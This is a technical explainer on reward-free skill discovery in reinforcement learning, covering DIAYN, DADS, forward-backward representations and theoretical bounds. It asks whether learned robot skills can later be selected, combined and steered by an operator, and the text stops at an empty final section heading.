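# Can agents trained without external rewards be steered afterwards? Skill repertoires as a control problem

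## Learning a repertoire of skills without an external reward

In unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns a set of behaviours before anyone gives it a task. A four-legged robot might learn a few dozen ways of moving, such as trotting forward, circling to the left or rolling onto its back. The hope is that a planner, a second learned program or a person can later choose and combine these behaviours without retraining the robot for each new task. But learning the behaviours does not guarantee that they can be directed.

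In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in short steps, observing the state of its environment and taking an action at each one. For a walking robot, the state might include the angle and speed of every joint and the tilt of the body, and the action might be a target position for each motor. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) writes the total reward as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

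Designers usually write a reward for one task, such as making a robot move forward quickly. This external reward tends to produce an agent that can do that task and little else.

### What "reward-free" means

Reward-free training replaces the external reward with an intrinsic objective, a number that the algorithm computes from the agent's own experience and tries to maximise. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, splits training into two phases. The agent first maximises an intrinsic reward for up to 2 million steps, then trains for another 100,000 steps on the external reward for a particular task. *URLB* calls the first phase "reward-free", which means only that the reward in that phase does not describe a task.

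In practice, designers often build their preferences into training that is meant to do without external rewards. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (Cui, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, on an intrinsic reward plus six hand-set penalties. The penalties discourage collisions, high motor torque, abrupt changes of action and bouncing of the body, among other things. None specifies where the robot should go, but together they rule out a lot of thrashing that a purely intrinsic objective might have favoured.

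### One exploring policy or many skills

Intrinsic objectives differ in what they produce by the end of training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, separates objectives that reward an agent for learning about its environment from those that reward it for mastering new skills.

Methods of the first sort are often called artificial curiosity. One version trains a model to predict the next state and rewards the agent where the prediction is wrong. Another trains a network to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and rewards the agent where the error is large, because a large error suggests that the state is unfamiliar. Both push the agent towards states it has not yet seen, so it explores well. But training usually produces a single policy that maps states to actions. An operator who wants the agent to turn left has no input to set and can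 only change the network's weights through more training. Five of the eight methods in the benchmark by Laskin and colleagues are of this general kind, counting two that reward the agent for visiting a wide variety of states.

The other three train a policy with an extra input, the skill code z, which can be a label from a list or a vector of numbers. The policy chooses actions based on both the state and z. Holding z fixed gives one skill, a behaviour that lasts many steps, and all the skills that one policy can perform make up its repertoire. Since z stays available after training, whoever sets it can change what the agent does without changing the weights. The rest of the question about steering therefore concerns agents with a skill code.

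### Mutual information and the DIAYN reward

An extra input is useless if the policy ignores it, so training has to tie the code to behaviour. Most methods do this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the quantities are the skill code, Z, and the states that the agent visits, S:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about which skill is running before seeing the robot's state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely skills, H(Z) is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the observer can always identify the skill from the state, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.39. If all four skills visit the same states equally often, seeing the state doesn't help identify the skill and the mutual information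 is zero.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, turned this quantity into a training signal. Their method, DIAYN, is old by the standards of the field but still serves as its reference point: the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains skill discovery through it, and Cui and colleagues measure their own method against variants of it. Because nobody can calculate exactly how likely each skill is given a state, DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate this probability, q(z | s). The agent's reward at each step is then

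log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability with which the algorithm picked that skill in the first place, and the logarithm is the natural one.

With four equally likely skills again, p(z) is 0.25. Suppose skill 2 is running and the discriminator assigns it a probability of 90% in the robot's current state. The reward is then ln(0.9/0.25), or 1.28. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, it assigns 25% and the reward is ln(0.25/0.25), which is 0. If it assigns the true skill only 5%, the reward is −1.61. The maximum reward is ln 4, the same 1.39 as before, because the average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information and equals it when the discriminator's probabilities are exactly right.

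Eysenbach and colleagues subtract log p(z), although it is a constant, because without this term the reward would never be above zero. An agent that loses points at every step does best by ending the episode as soon as it can, for instance by falling over.

Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator. The algorithm draws a skill at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The policy learns to reach states that identify the skill, and the discriminator learns to identify the skill from those states. Training is cooperative because both networks perform better when the skills are easier to tell apart. DIAYN also gives a small bonus for acting at random. This pushes skills apart, because a skill that moves erratically is recognisable only if it stays far from the states that other skills visit. The algorithm draws all skills equally often throughout training.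 In an earlier method that learned these frequencies, the more distinctive skills were drawn more often and improved further, until only a handful of skills were still in use.

This reward does not measure whether a skill is any good. Eysenbach and colleagues noted that a slight difference in state is enough to make two skills distinguishable, and later work found this problem in practice. One of the baselines that Cui and colleagues tested was a DIAYN-style agent with 100 skill codes whose discriminator saw everything about the robot's motion, including its joint angles. The agent's reward rose faster than that of any other version, but most of its skills consisted of standing still in different poses. These poses earned a high reward because they were easy to tell apart.

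Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* that mutual information mostly determines which behaviour goes with which code, and that the behaviours have to come from somewhere else, such as random exploration, example motions or a task. This seems right for complicated bodies, where two skills can differ in countless trivial ways. On that view, a high intrinsic reward is evidence that the code controls something, but not that it controls anything a user would care about.

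### Options and two-level control

The idea of directing an agent through long-lasting behaviours is older than reward-free training. Sutton and colleagues formalised it in 1999 as options. An option has three parts: a policy, a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set, the states in which the option is available. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states in which there is a door.

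Since options have definite endings, an agent can carry out one after another, and a second policy can choose among options as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. This second policy, the high-level controller, picks a skill, and the low-level policy turns that skill into motor commands until the controller picks again.

Reward-free skills fit this scheme as rather bare options. The policy is there. The stopping rule is normally just a timer. In the experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues, a learned high-level controller held each skill for 100 steps when steering a simulated ant between waypoints and for 10 steps when taking a simulated runner over hurdles. With 100-step skills, a run of 1,000 steps comes down to 10 choices, which is why the arrangement can help on long tasks. A planner can also fill the upper level, as in Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised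 Discovery of Skills*, and a 2020 experiment used that approach on a physical four-legged robot. So can a person. Rho and colleagues trained agents in competitive games with a high-level policy that chose among five or six skills every 10 steps, then removed that policy and mapped the skills to keys on a keyboard. (Winning the game was an external reward, so their agents are not reward-free, though the control arrangement is the same.)

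Skills learned without an external reward usually lack one part of an option, the initiation set. Methods such as DIAYN make every skill available in every state, and training does not record where each skill works and where it fails.

### Five questions about steering

Whether such an agent can be steered depends on several questions that can be answered separately with evidence. Suppose an operator wants a walking robot with 20 skill codes to cross a room, go around a table and stop at the door. The robot would need a favourable answer to most of the questions below to succeed, and an unfavourable answer to any one of them could make it fail.

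#### Coverage

A repertoire's coverage is the share it contains of the behaviours a user might want. To cross the room, the robot needs a skill that moves it in a roughly straight line, and training may not produce one. The simulated ant of Eysenbach and colleagues learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line.

Coverage of this sort is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of what users might want, so researchers tend to measure coverage of states instead. Cui and colleagues ran each skill for 20 seconds in simulation, divided each dimension of the robot's velocity, rotation and tilt into 50 bins, and counted the share of bins that the skills reached. Their method reached 58.7%, against 49.6% for the best baseline and 22.2% for the one that mostly stood still. These figures indicate how varied the movement was, but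 the measure treats each dimension separately, so a robot with one skill that runs and another that spins gets credit for speed and for turning even if it cannot turn at speed. The measure also leaves out joint angles, which is how the motionless skills differed from each other. Leaving them out is sensible for studying locomotion, but it means the score depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

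#### Repeatability

Repeatability is how similar the outcomes are when the operator uses the same code from similar states. If code 7 turned the robot left by 30 degrees yesterday, it should do about the same today.

Skills can earn the maximum DIAYN reward without letting an operator predict closely where the agent will be. Eysenbach and colleagues work out the best possible pair of skills on a square grid without the bonus for randomness. In one solution, the first skill roams the top half of the grid and the second roams the bottom half, each spending equal time in every cell of its half. The discriminator is then always right, so the reward is at its maximum. But on an 8 by 8 grid, an operator who selects the first skill knows only that the agent will be in one of 32 cells.

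*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) writes the same mutual information as H(S) − H(S | Z), where H(S | Z) is the uncertainty about the state once the skill is known. This uncertainty is close to what an operator means by an unreliable skill. In the grid example, H(S) is ln 64, or 4.16, and H(S | Z) is ln 32, or 3.47. The difference of 0.69 is the maximum for two skills, even though most of the uncertainty about the state remains.

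Sharma and colleagues designed DADS with this problem in mind. It learns a policy and a model, called skill dynamics, that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill code. The agent receives a high reward when the model predicts the next state well from the current skill code but poorly from other codes drawn at random. The reward therefore favors behavior that is both predictable and distinctive.

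#### Selection

Selection means finding the right code for the job. With 20 labels, the operator can try them all, score each one and keep the best. Eysenbach and colleagues did this to choose a starting point for further training. It works, but scoring the skills requires an external reward, which training did without. If the code is a vector of continuous numbers, the operator can't try every value, so something like the skill dynamics model has to predict what each candidate would do.

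Demonstrations are another way to specify the task. Given a sequence of states from an expert, Eysenbach and colleagues chose the code to which the discriminator assigned the highest probability of having produced it. On a simulated two-legged runner, this reproduced three of four demonstrations and failed on a handstand. The repertoire may have lacked a handstand (a failure of coverage), or it may have contained one that the matching missed (a failure of selection), and these problems have different remedies.

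#### Composition

Composition means performing several skills in sequence or at once to do something that none does alone. Our robot has to walk, turn around the table and walk again. Each skill must begin in whatever state the last one left, possibly mid-stride. DIAYN holds a single skill for a whole training episode, so training does not deliberately include switching. The skills also have no initiation sets, which the controller could use to determine when a switch is safe.

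Switching between skills can also extend what an agent can do. Rho and colleagues trained a humanoid robot in simulated boxing and found that switching from one skill to another made it lean backwards, and switching back let it use the momentum of the lean to throw a strong forward punch. They point out that this conflicts with repeatability, because the same key does different things depending on what came before. They argue that a key needs a consistent meaning only within a small number of situations that a player can learn to recognise. This is plausible for a practised player with five or six keys, but less so with a hundred codes.

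#### Exclusion

Exclusion means keeping the agent from performing skills that the user does not want. An objective that rewards variety will naturally produce some of these. Eysenbach and colleagues report skills such as falling over and diving, which are distinguishable from other skills but would be expensive on real hardware.

Some methods act during training. The penalties of Cui and colleagues are a simple case, and *COLLIE* (2026) describes work that adds safety constraints to skill learning or trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The alternative is to leave training unchanged and remove the codes that produce unwanted behaviour from the operator's list. This takes little effort, but it depends on how well the operator knows what each code does in every state, and it doesn't prevent unwanted behaviour that arises when the agent switches skills. The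 boxing robot's backward lean came from such a switch, so an operator who had tested each code on its own would not have known to forbid it.

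## What theory guarantees when the task arrives after training

Ideally, an operator would have a guarantee, before choosing a task, that the agent will perform it nearly as well as an agent trained for that task alone. Theorists have proved several such guarantees for small or idealised environments, and the proofs also help explain which instructions are likely to fail in larger ones.

### Exploring enough to plan for any reward

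The most complete guarantee concerns an agent that learns no skills. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split the problem into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of H-step episodes in an environment with S states and A actions, and records which states follow which actions. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and must compute a policy from the records alone. The policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

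During exploration, the algorithm sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in a given state at a given time step, and uses an existing reinforcement learning method to find policies that get there. It repeats this for every state and time step. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection, estimates the probability of every transition from the results, and plans with those estimates. The algorithm can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's expected reward.

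For small ε, the number of episodes needed grows as H⁵S²A/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. With high probability, the recorded data are then good enough for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each new one after seeing how the agent handled the last. Jin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. When the reward is available from the start, the corresponding minimum is SAH²/ε², which is smaller by a factor of S. In a maze with 100 states, leaving the task open therefore requires roughly 100 times as much exploration.

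Researchers soon tightened these results. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several bounds with a smaller power of H, though they still contain S². It also describes a result for an agent that faces only N reward functions, in which log N replaces the extra factor of S. For a thousand possible tasks in the same maze, that factor would be about 7 instead of 100.

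We can learn little about a robot from these bounds. If we divide the range of each of the 12 joints of a Unitree A1 into 10 positions, we get 10¹² states before counting speeds or the tilt of the body, and S² is 10²⁴. At one episode per second, 10²⁴ episodes would take about 30 million billion years. But the calculation assumes that nothing learned in one state carries over to another, whereas a knee bent at 30 degrees behaves much like one bent at 31. So we can't conclude from the bound that preparing a robot for every reward is impossible.

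One way to let experience carry over between states is to describe them by d features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) does this, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for such a setting that grows as d³H⁶/ε² and does not depend on the number of states. However, the designer has to supply features in which the environment's transitions are linear, and such features are generally not available for a legged robot.

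### Where diverse skills lie among all possible behaviours

With a repertoire of skills, the operator chooses a code instead of planning. This works well for every reward only if the repertoire contains a good skill for each one. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) determined whether it does when the skills maximise mutual information, the quantity behind DIAYN.

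A policy can be described by its state distribution, the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's score is the sum of each state's share times its reward. With three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents spending all the time in one state.

The agent usually can't reach every point in this triangle. Suppose an agent moves on a slippery floor between a left room, a right room and the doorway connecting them. It has three actions, and each leads to the same probabilities wherever the agent starts:

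| Action | Left room | Right room | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Go right | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Aim for the doorway | 35% | 35% | 30% |

Over a long run, the state distribution of any policy is a weighted average of these three rows. The achievable distributions therefore form a smaller triangle inside the full one, with the three rows as its corners. Whatever the reward, one of these corners is optimal, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. In a larger environment with S states and A actions, the achievable distributions form a many-sided version of this triangle, with up to A^S corners.

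Mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's state distribution, p, and the average distribution of all the skills, q. This divergence measures the distance between the two as the sum of p ln(p/q) over states. Maximising mutual information pushes the skills as far from their average as they can go, which is always to a corner of the set of achievable state distributions, so every skill is optimal for some reward.

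However, some corners may get no skill. In the example, mutual information is highest when the agent has two skills, going left and going right, and uses them equally often. Their average is 45% left, 45% right and 10% doorway. Each skill is 0.31 away from this average, while the doorway corner is only 0.15 away. Adding the doorway as a third, equally likely skill would lower the mutual information from 0.31 to 0.24, because the doorway skill resembles a blend of the other two. If the designer requires three equally likely codes, as in DIAYN, having two identical skills for one room and one skill for the other would give a mutual information of 0.28, which is higher than with three different skills.

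Suppose the operator wants the agent to spend as much time as possible in the doorway. The best policy would spend 30% of its time there, but each of the two learned skills spends 10%, and no pattern of switching between them changes that figure.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences in the geometry, these methods learn at most S distinct skills, where S is the number of states. The average distribution has S − 1 free coordinates, and the common distance from the average to the skills is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so S skills determine all S unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent would learn at most 10 distinct skills, although the shape could have up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) corners.

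The limit of S skills hardly matters for a robot with a practically endless number of states. It does matter that the objective leaves out behaviours that look like a mixture of other behaviours, however useful they are. This is why the doorway skill is missing, and better training would not fix this problem.

The same skills are nevertheless a good starting point if the agent can keep learning once it receives a reward. Eysenbach and colleagues define the loss from adapting as the reward that the agent still misses afterwards plus the divergence of its new state distribution from the one it started with. They find that, when an adversary picks the reward, the starting distribution that keeps this loss lowest is the average distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information. Pushing the skills apart leaves their average in the middle, so in the example no achievable behaviour is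 more than 0.31 away from it. The agent can produce this average by picking a skill at random and running it.

This result assumes idealised learning, in which the agent adjusts its state distribution directly and exactly. A real algorithm changes a network's weights and has to find out by trial how they affect the states the agent visits. The result also concerns retraining, so it offers little to an operator who can only set the code.

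### Turning a reward into a code

*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) presents a method called a forward-backward representation, which researchers have since used on humanoid robots. The method trains a policy whose codes stand for rewards, so an operator can calculate the code for a task instead of searching for it. The formula for the code follows in four steps.

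First, take a fixed policy π and let M(s, a, s′) be the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s′ after taking action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The value of that action under a reward r is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. M depends on the environment and the policy but not on the reward, so the agent can learn it before anyone specifies a task.

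Second, storing M for every policy would take far too much space, so two networks approximate it. For each skill code z, the networks should satisfy

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

where F and B each produce d numbers, the dot means multiplying them pairwise and adding up, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. F, the forward function, describes where skill z leads from here. B, the backward function, describes how a state can be reached.

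Third, putting this into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · E[B(s)r(s)]

where E is the average over the training data. The second factor is a list of d numbers that doesn't depend on the agent's state, its action or its policy. Touati and Ollivier use it as the code: z = E[B(s)r(s)].

Fourth, they define the policy for code z as always taking the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When z comes from the reward r, this number is the action's value under r. The policy therefore always takes the best action given how it will behave afterwards, which makes it optimal.

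After training, an operator can compute the code for a reward r just by averaging B(s)r(s) over recorded states, with no planning or further learning. The code for reaching state g is B(g). The code for reaching g while avoiding state h is B(g) − λB(h), where λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent weighs this penalty against the reward, so it may still enter h if the detour is long. If the two networks were exact, the policy would be optimal from every state, so the operator could change the code at any moment, wherever the last skill had left the agent.

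### Rewards that the features cannot express

A code with d numbers can't hold every possible reward. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, worked out what happens to the rest. They showed that F(s, a, z) · z is the value of an action under the reward

r̂(s) = B(s) · (E[BBᵀ])⁻¹ z

where E[BBᵀ] is a d × d table of the average products of the features. Substituting z = E[B(s)r(s)] turns this into the standard formula for least-squares regression. The agent therefore pursues r̂, the closest fit to the requested reward that a weighted sum of the learned features can give. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes the method in the same way, as a projection of the reward onto its features. The policy is certain to be optimal only for rewards that the features fit exactly.

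A small example shows how badly the fit can go. Suppose there are three equally likely states at x = −1, 0 and 1, and B has two features, the constant 1 and the position x. The average products are 1 for the constant with itself, 2/3 for x with itself, and 0 for the two together. The table gives the result for three instructions:

| Instruction | Reward at −1, 0, 1 | Code z | Fitted reward at −1, 0, 1 |
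|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the right end | 0, 0, 1 | (1/3, 1/3) | −1/6, 1/3, 5/6 |
| Go to the middle | 0, 1, 0 | (1/3, 0) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Stay out of the middle | 1, 0, 1 | (2/3, 0) | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |

The first instruction is preserved because the fitted reward is highest at the right end. The second becomes a constant reward of 1/3. Every policy earns the same under a constant reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the middle. The third instruction, the opposite of the second, also becomes a constant. The calculation returns a valid code each time, so the operator gets no warning that the second and third instructions have been lost.

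A third feature, x², would solve the problem, since 1 − x² is exactly the reward for the middle. But the code then has as many numbers as there are states. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles. With a smaller d, the error in the predicted value can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. (A wrong prediction of value doesn't always lead to a wrong action, since the agent only needs to rank its actions correctly.)

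How much this matters depends on which features the networks learn. Touati and Ollivier expected that with a small d, the networks would favour features that vary smoothly over long distances, at the expense of local detail. Their experiment in a simulated maze fits this expectation. With d = 25, the agent often stopped right next to its goal rather than on it, and the predicted values were visibly blurrier than with d = 75. But about 100 features were enough to navigate the video game Ms. Pacman from screen images. A small d is therefore more likely to be enough for broad instructions such as "go to the far side of the room" than for precise ones such as "stop exactly here".

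The least-squares fit also depends on an assumption about which tasks are likely. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that pursuing the fitted reward is the best use of a code on average if the reward in each state is independent of the reward in every other state. The proof does not cover other kinds of task, such as reaching a single goal chosen at random. In the three-state example, the three single goals have different codes, (1/3, −1/3), (1/3, 0) and (1/3, 1/3). If the designer knew that every task would be a single goal, the policy could learn to treat (1/3, 0) as an instruction to go to the middle. This would recover some of what the fit loses, but it requires knowing the kind of task in advance.

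### Skill learning as maximising control

Many instructions only require the agent to reach some state, which is simpler than maximizing an arbitrary reward. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) examines why skills trained for diversity should help with these tasks. It distinguishes three versions. With a persistent goal, the agent earns reward every time it visits the goal state. With exact timing, it must be in the goal state at step K. With an opportunity window, it must reach the goal state within K steps, and arriving sooner may earn more reward.

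The best policy can differ between the three. In one of their examples, an agent has to cross a river to reach its goal. It can jump, which is quick but usually fails, or take a bridge, which is slower. The right choice depends on the deadline and on how much delay matters.

Their measure of control is goal sensitivity. This is the agent's average performance when it pursues the goal it was given, minus its average performance on that goal when it pursues one picked at random. For persistent goals and exact timing, they prove that

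average performance = goal sensitivity + 1/N

where N is the number of states. An agent that ignored its instructions would score 1/N on average, and everything above that comes from responding to them. For these two versions of the task, maximising control and maximising performance are the same thing. For opportunity windows, goal sensitivity gives only a lower limit on performance, and the policy with the most control is not always the best one.

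In the example with two rooms and a doorway, suppose the agent must be in the requested place after one step. If it has only the two skills that maximise mutual information, and uses "go left" when asked for the doorway, it succeeds 80% of the time for each room and 10% of the time for the doorway. The average is 56.7%, so its goal sensitivity is 56.7 − 33.3, or about 23 percentage points. With the doorway skill as well, the average would be 63%.

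Modirshanechi and colleagues then connect performance to mutual information. For exact timing, let I be the mutual information between the requested goal and the state at step K, and let x be the average success rate. One of their bounds is

I ≥ ln N − h(x) − (1 − x) ln(N − 1)

where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). This means that an agent with low mutual information can't have a high success rate. A second bound works in the other direction and gives a minimum success rate for a given I. In the two-skill example, I is 0.28, and together the bounds place the success rate between about 45% and 70%. The range is wide, but it closes at 100% as I approaches its maximum of ln 3.

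The minimum holds only if the policy is consistent, meaning the agent does at least as well at reaching a goal when pursuing it as when pursuing any other goal. Without this condition, the operator could have the codes the wrong way round. An agent that goes right when asked for the left room, and left when asked for the right room, has the same mutual information of 0.28 but succeeds only 10% of the time. The theorem therefore applies only once someone has matched skills to goals sensibly, which is the problem of selection.

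Skill learning also maximises a slightly different quantity, because it normally treats all skills as equally likely, while the operator's goals may require some skills more often than others. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the difference is small when the goals require all skills about equally often. They conclude that adding skills may not improve performance if few goals require them.

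The training objective also has to match the task. For exact timing, skills should end in different states, and for persistent goals, they should visit different states over time. Skills that take different routes to the same place can satisfy an objective that rewards different trajectories, but they would give the operator no control over where the agent ends up. For opportunity windows, such as asking a robot to be at the door within a minute, the link between diversity and performance is weaker, and the best objective is still an open question.

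These proofs assume a finite number of states, actions and skills, and a fixed rule that assigns one skill to each goal. They also assume that a goal specifies the entire state. But a person who sends a robot to the door cares about its position and probably not about its knee angles. Extending the proofs to such goals would require measuring diversity only in the variables that matter to the user, so the designer would need to know roughly what those are before training.

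### Imperfect networks and unvisited states

Some of the theory allows for imperfect training. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the product F · B is wrong by at most ε on average, from every starting state and action, the policy's total reward is within 3ε·R/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where R is the largest reward available in a single step. Since no policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ), an error of 0.01 would reduce the total reward by at most 3% of that maximum. But the quantity that F · B approximates has an average value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, so keeping the error to 0.01 requires an accuracy of one part in 10,000. A designer can't easily check whether the networks are this accurate, because training compares their predictions with their own later predictions and does not measure the true error.

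It is also unclear whether training converges. For a fixed policy, the standard argument is that every update shrinks the error by at least a factor of γ. Zheng and colleagues show that this argument fails for forward-backward representations, because the policy depends on F while the target for F depends on the policy. They do not prove that training fails to converge, but in an environment with three states and three actions, the method still had clear errors in its predictions and policies after 100,000 training steps. They propose a simpler version that learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data. In the same environment, its errors fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. However, each code gives only one round of improvement over the original policy, which may fall short of the best behaviour.

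The geometric results have a similar gap. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that every skill can have its own network weights. In practice, all skills share one network, which may be unable to produce some behaviours that the environment allows.

Better networks would not help with states the agent has never visited. The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues addresses this by seeking out every state that some policy can reach with reasonable probability. But it leaves out states that are less likely to be reached, which may be unacceptable to an operator worried about a rare fall that would destroy the robot.

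Forward-backward training has no such procedure and relies on whatever data it receives. It encodes a task as an average over recorded states, so a state missing from the records contributes nothing. If a robot never encountered stairs during training, adding a large penalty for going near them doesn't change the average, and the robot behaves as it would have without the penalty.

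## Choosing and combining skills in simulation

The proofs are little help in predicting how well someone could direct a robot with many joints, so researchers have tested this in simulators, programs that calculate how a robot or game character moves. They usually freeze the skill policy's weights, then let either a planner or a learned controller set the skill code.

A planner uses a model of what each skill does to predict where different sequences of skills would lead. It scores the predictions with the task's reward and starts executing the best sequence. The agent needs no further training, but the model has to be accurate and the planner has to be able to calculate the reward from a predicted state.

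A learned controller doesn't need a model, because it learns by trial and error which skill works in which state. However, it has to practise each new task with a reward. Researchers still use learned controllers. *COLLIE* trains one that picks a skill every 25 steps, and the controller in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) picks one every 50 steps. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) tests whether frozen skills help a controller in layouts the agent has not seen.

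In 2019, Sharma and colleagues tried both approaches on the same simulated robot, using skills from their method DADS (Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills).

### An objective for predictable skills

DADS maximises the mutual information between the skill code z and the next state s′, given the current state s:

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′ | s) − H(s′ | s, z)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for an observer who doesn't know which skill is being used. It is high when different skills lead to different places, so it rewards diversity. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the skill, and subtracting it rewards predictability.

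Suppose a robot on a grid can step north, east, south or west, and has four equally likely skills:

| What the skills do | Uncertainty without knowing the skill | Uncertainty knowing the skill | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each steps in its own direction | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Each steps in a random direction | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| All step north | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first repertoire is useful to a planner, and it is also the only one that scores above zero. The two roaming skills that earn the maximum DIAYN reward on a square grid would score zero here, because knowing which skill is running does not make the next step any easier to predict.

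The same mutual information equals H(z | s) − H(z | s′, s), which is highest when an observer can't tell which skill is running from the robot's current state but can tell from its next movement. Whereas DIAYN pushes skills into separate regions, DADS favours skills that start from the same state and lead away from it in different directions. This suits a planner, which has to choose among skills from wherever the robot is.

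### From the objective to a reward

Calculating this quantity exactly would require p(s′ | s, z), the true probability of each next state under each skill, and the algorithm has no formula for it. DADS therefore trains the skill dynamics model, q(s′ | s, z), to estimate it. The mutual information then splits into two parts:

I(s′; z | s) = E[log q(s′ | s, z) − log p(s′ | s)] + E[D(p ‖ q)]

E is the average over the agent's experience, and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's estimates. Since this divergence is never negative, the first part is a lower bound on the mutual information. Improving the model shrinks the divergence and brings the bound closer to the mutual information.

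The bound still contains an unknown, p(s′ | s), which is the probability of the next state when the skill could be any of them. To estimate it, DADS draws L skill codes at random and averages the model's predictions for them. The reward for each step is then

r = log [q(s′ | s, z) / Σ q(s′ | s, zᵢ)] + log L

where the sum runs over the L random codes. This is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the observed movement under the skill in use, divided by its average probability under the random codes.

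Suppose the robot moves left and the model gives this movement a probability of 0.6 under the current skill. For four random codes, the model gives 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.05. The reward is ln(0.6/0.05), or 2.48. If the current skill were erratic, the model might give the movement a probability of only 0.06, and the reward would fall to 0.18. If every skill moved the robot left with a probability of 0.6, the reward would be zero. For continuous states, these numbers are probability densities, but the calculation is the same. Sharma and colleagues used 500 random codes when z was continuous, and summed over every skill when z was a label from a list.

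Replacing p(s′ | s, z) with the model can only lower the estimate of mutual information, but replacing p(s′ | s) with an average can only raise it. The final estimate may therefore be above or below the true value, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

Drawing the codes without regard to the state also assumes that every skill is equally likely to be running in every state. They consider this reasonable for walking, since a gait should be usable from any state. It would be less reasonable for a robot arm, where a skill for turning a handle is useful only when the hand is near one. Switching to a new random code at every step would make the assumption true, but when they tried this, the agent no longer learned useful skills.

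### The training loop

Most of the experiments use the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a skill code at random, hold it for an episode of 200 steps, and repeat with new codes until there are 2,000 steps of experience, covering about ten skills.
2. Update the skill dynamics model so that it gives a higher probability to the movements that followed each code.
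3. Calculate the reward for every recorded step with the updated model.
4. Train the policy to collect more of this reward, with a small bonus for acting at random, and then gather new experience.

The policy and the model improve each other, because the policy gets more reward for skills that the model predicts well, and regular skills are easier to predict. A later version reuses old experience, which made training on a physical robot feasible, as Sharma (2020) explains in *DADS*, an article on Google's AI blog.

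Rewarding predictability also affects which skills an agent learns. A simulated two-legged runner learned several ways to run forwards and backwards, but training discouraged flips because their landings are hard to predict. The same runner had learned to flip with DIAYN. Leaving out flips can help protect a robot without anyone having to prohibit them explicitly, but it is a drawback for users who want that skill.

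Sharma and colleagues made some design choices to suit navigation. The policy generally doesn't receive the robot's position on the ground, so a skill should work the same way everywhere. In the main Ant experiments, they also restricted the skill dynamics model to the robot's x and y coordinates, so skills earned a reward only for moving the body in different directions, not for holding the legs differently. The agent still received no reward for reaching any particular place, but the designers had chosen which differences between skills to reward.

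### Planning with skill codes

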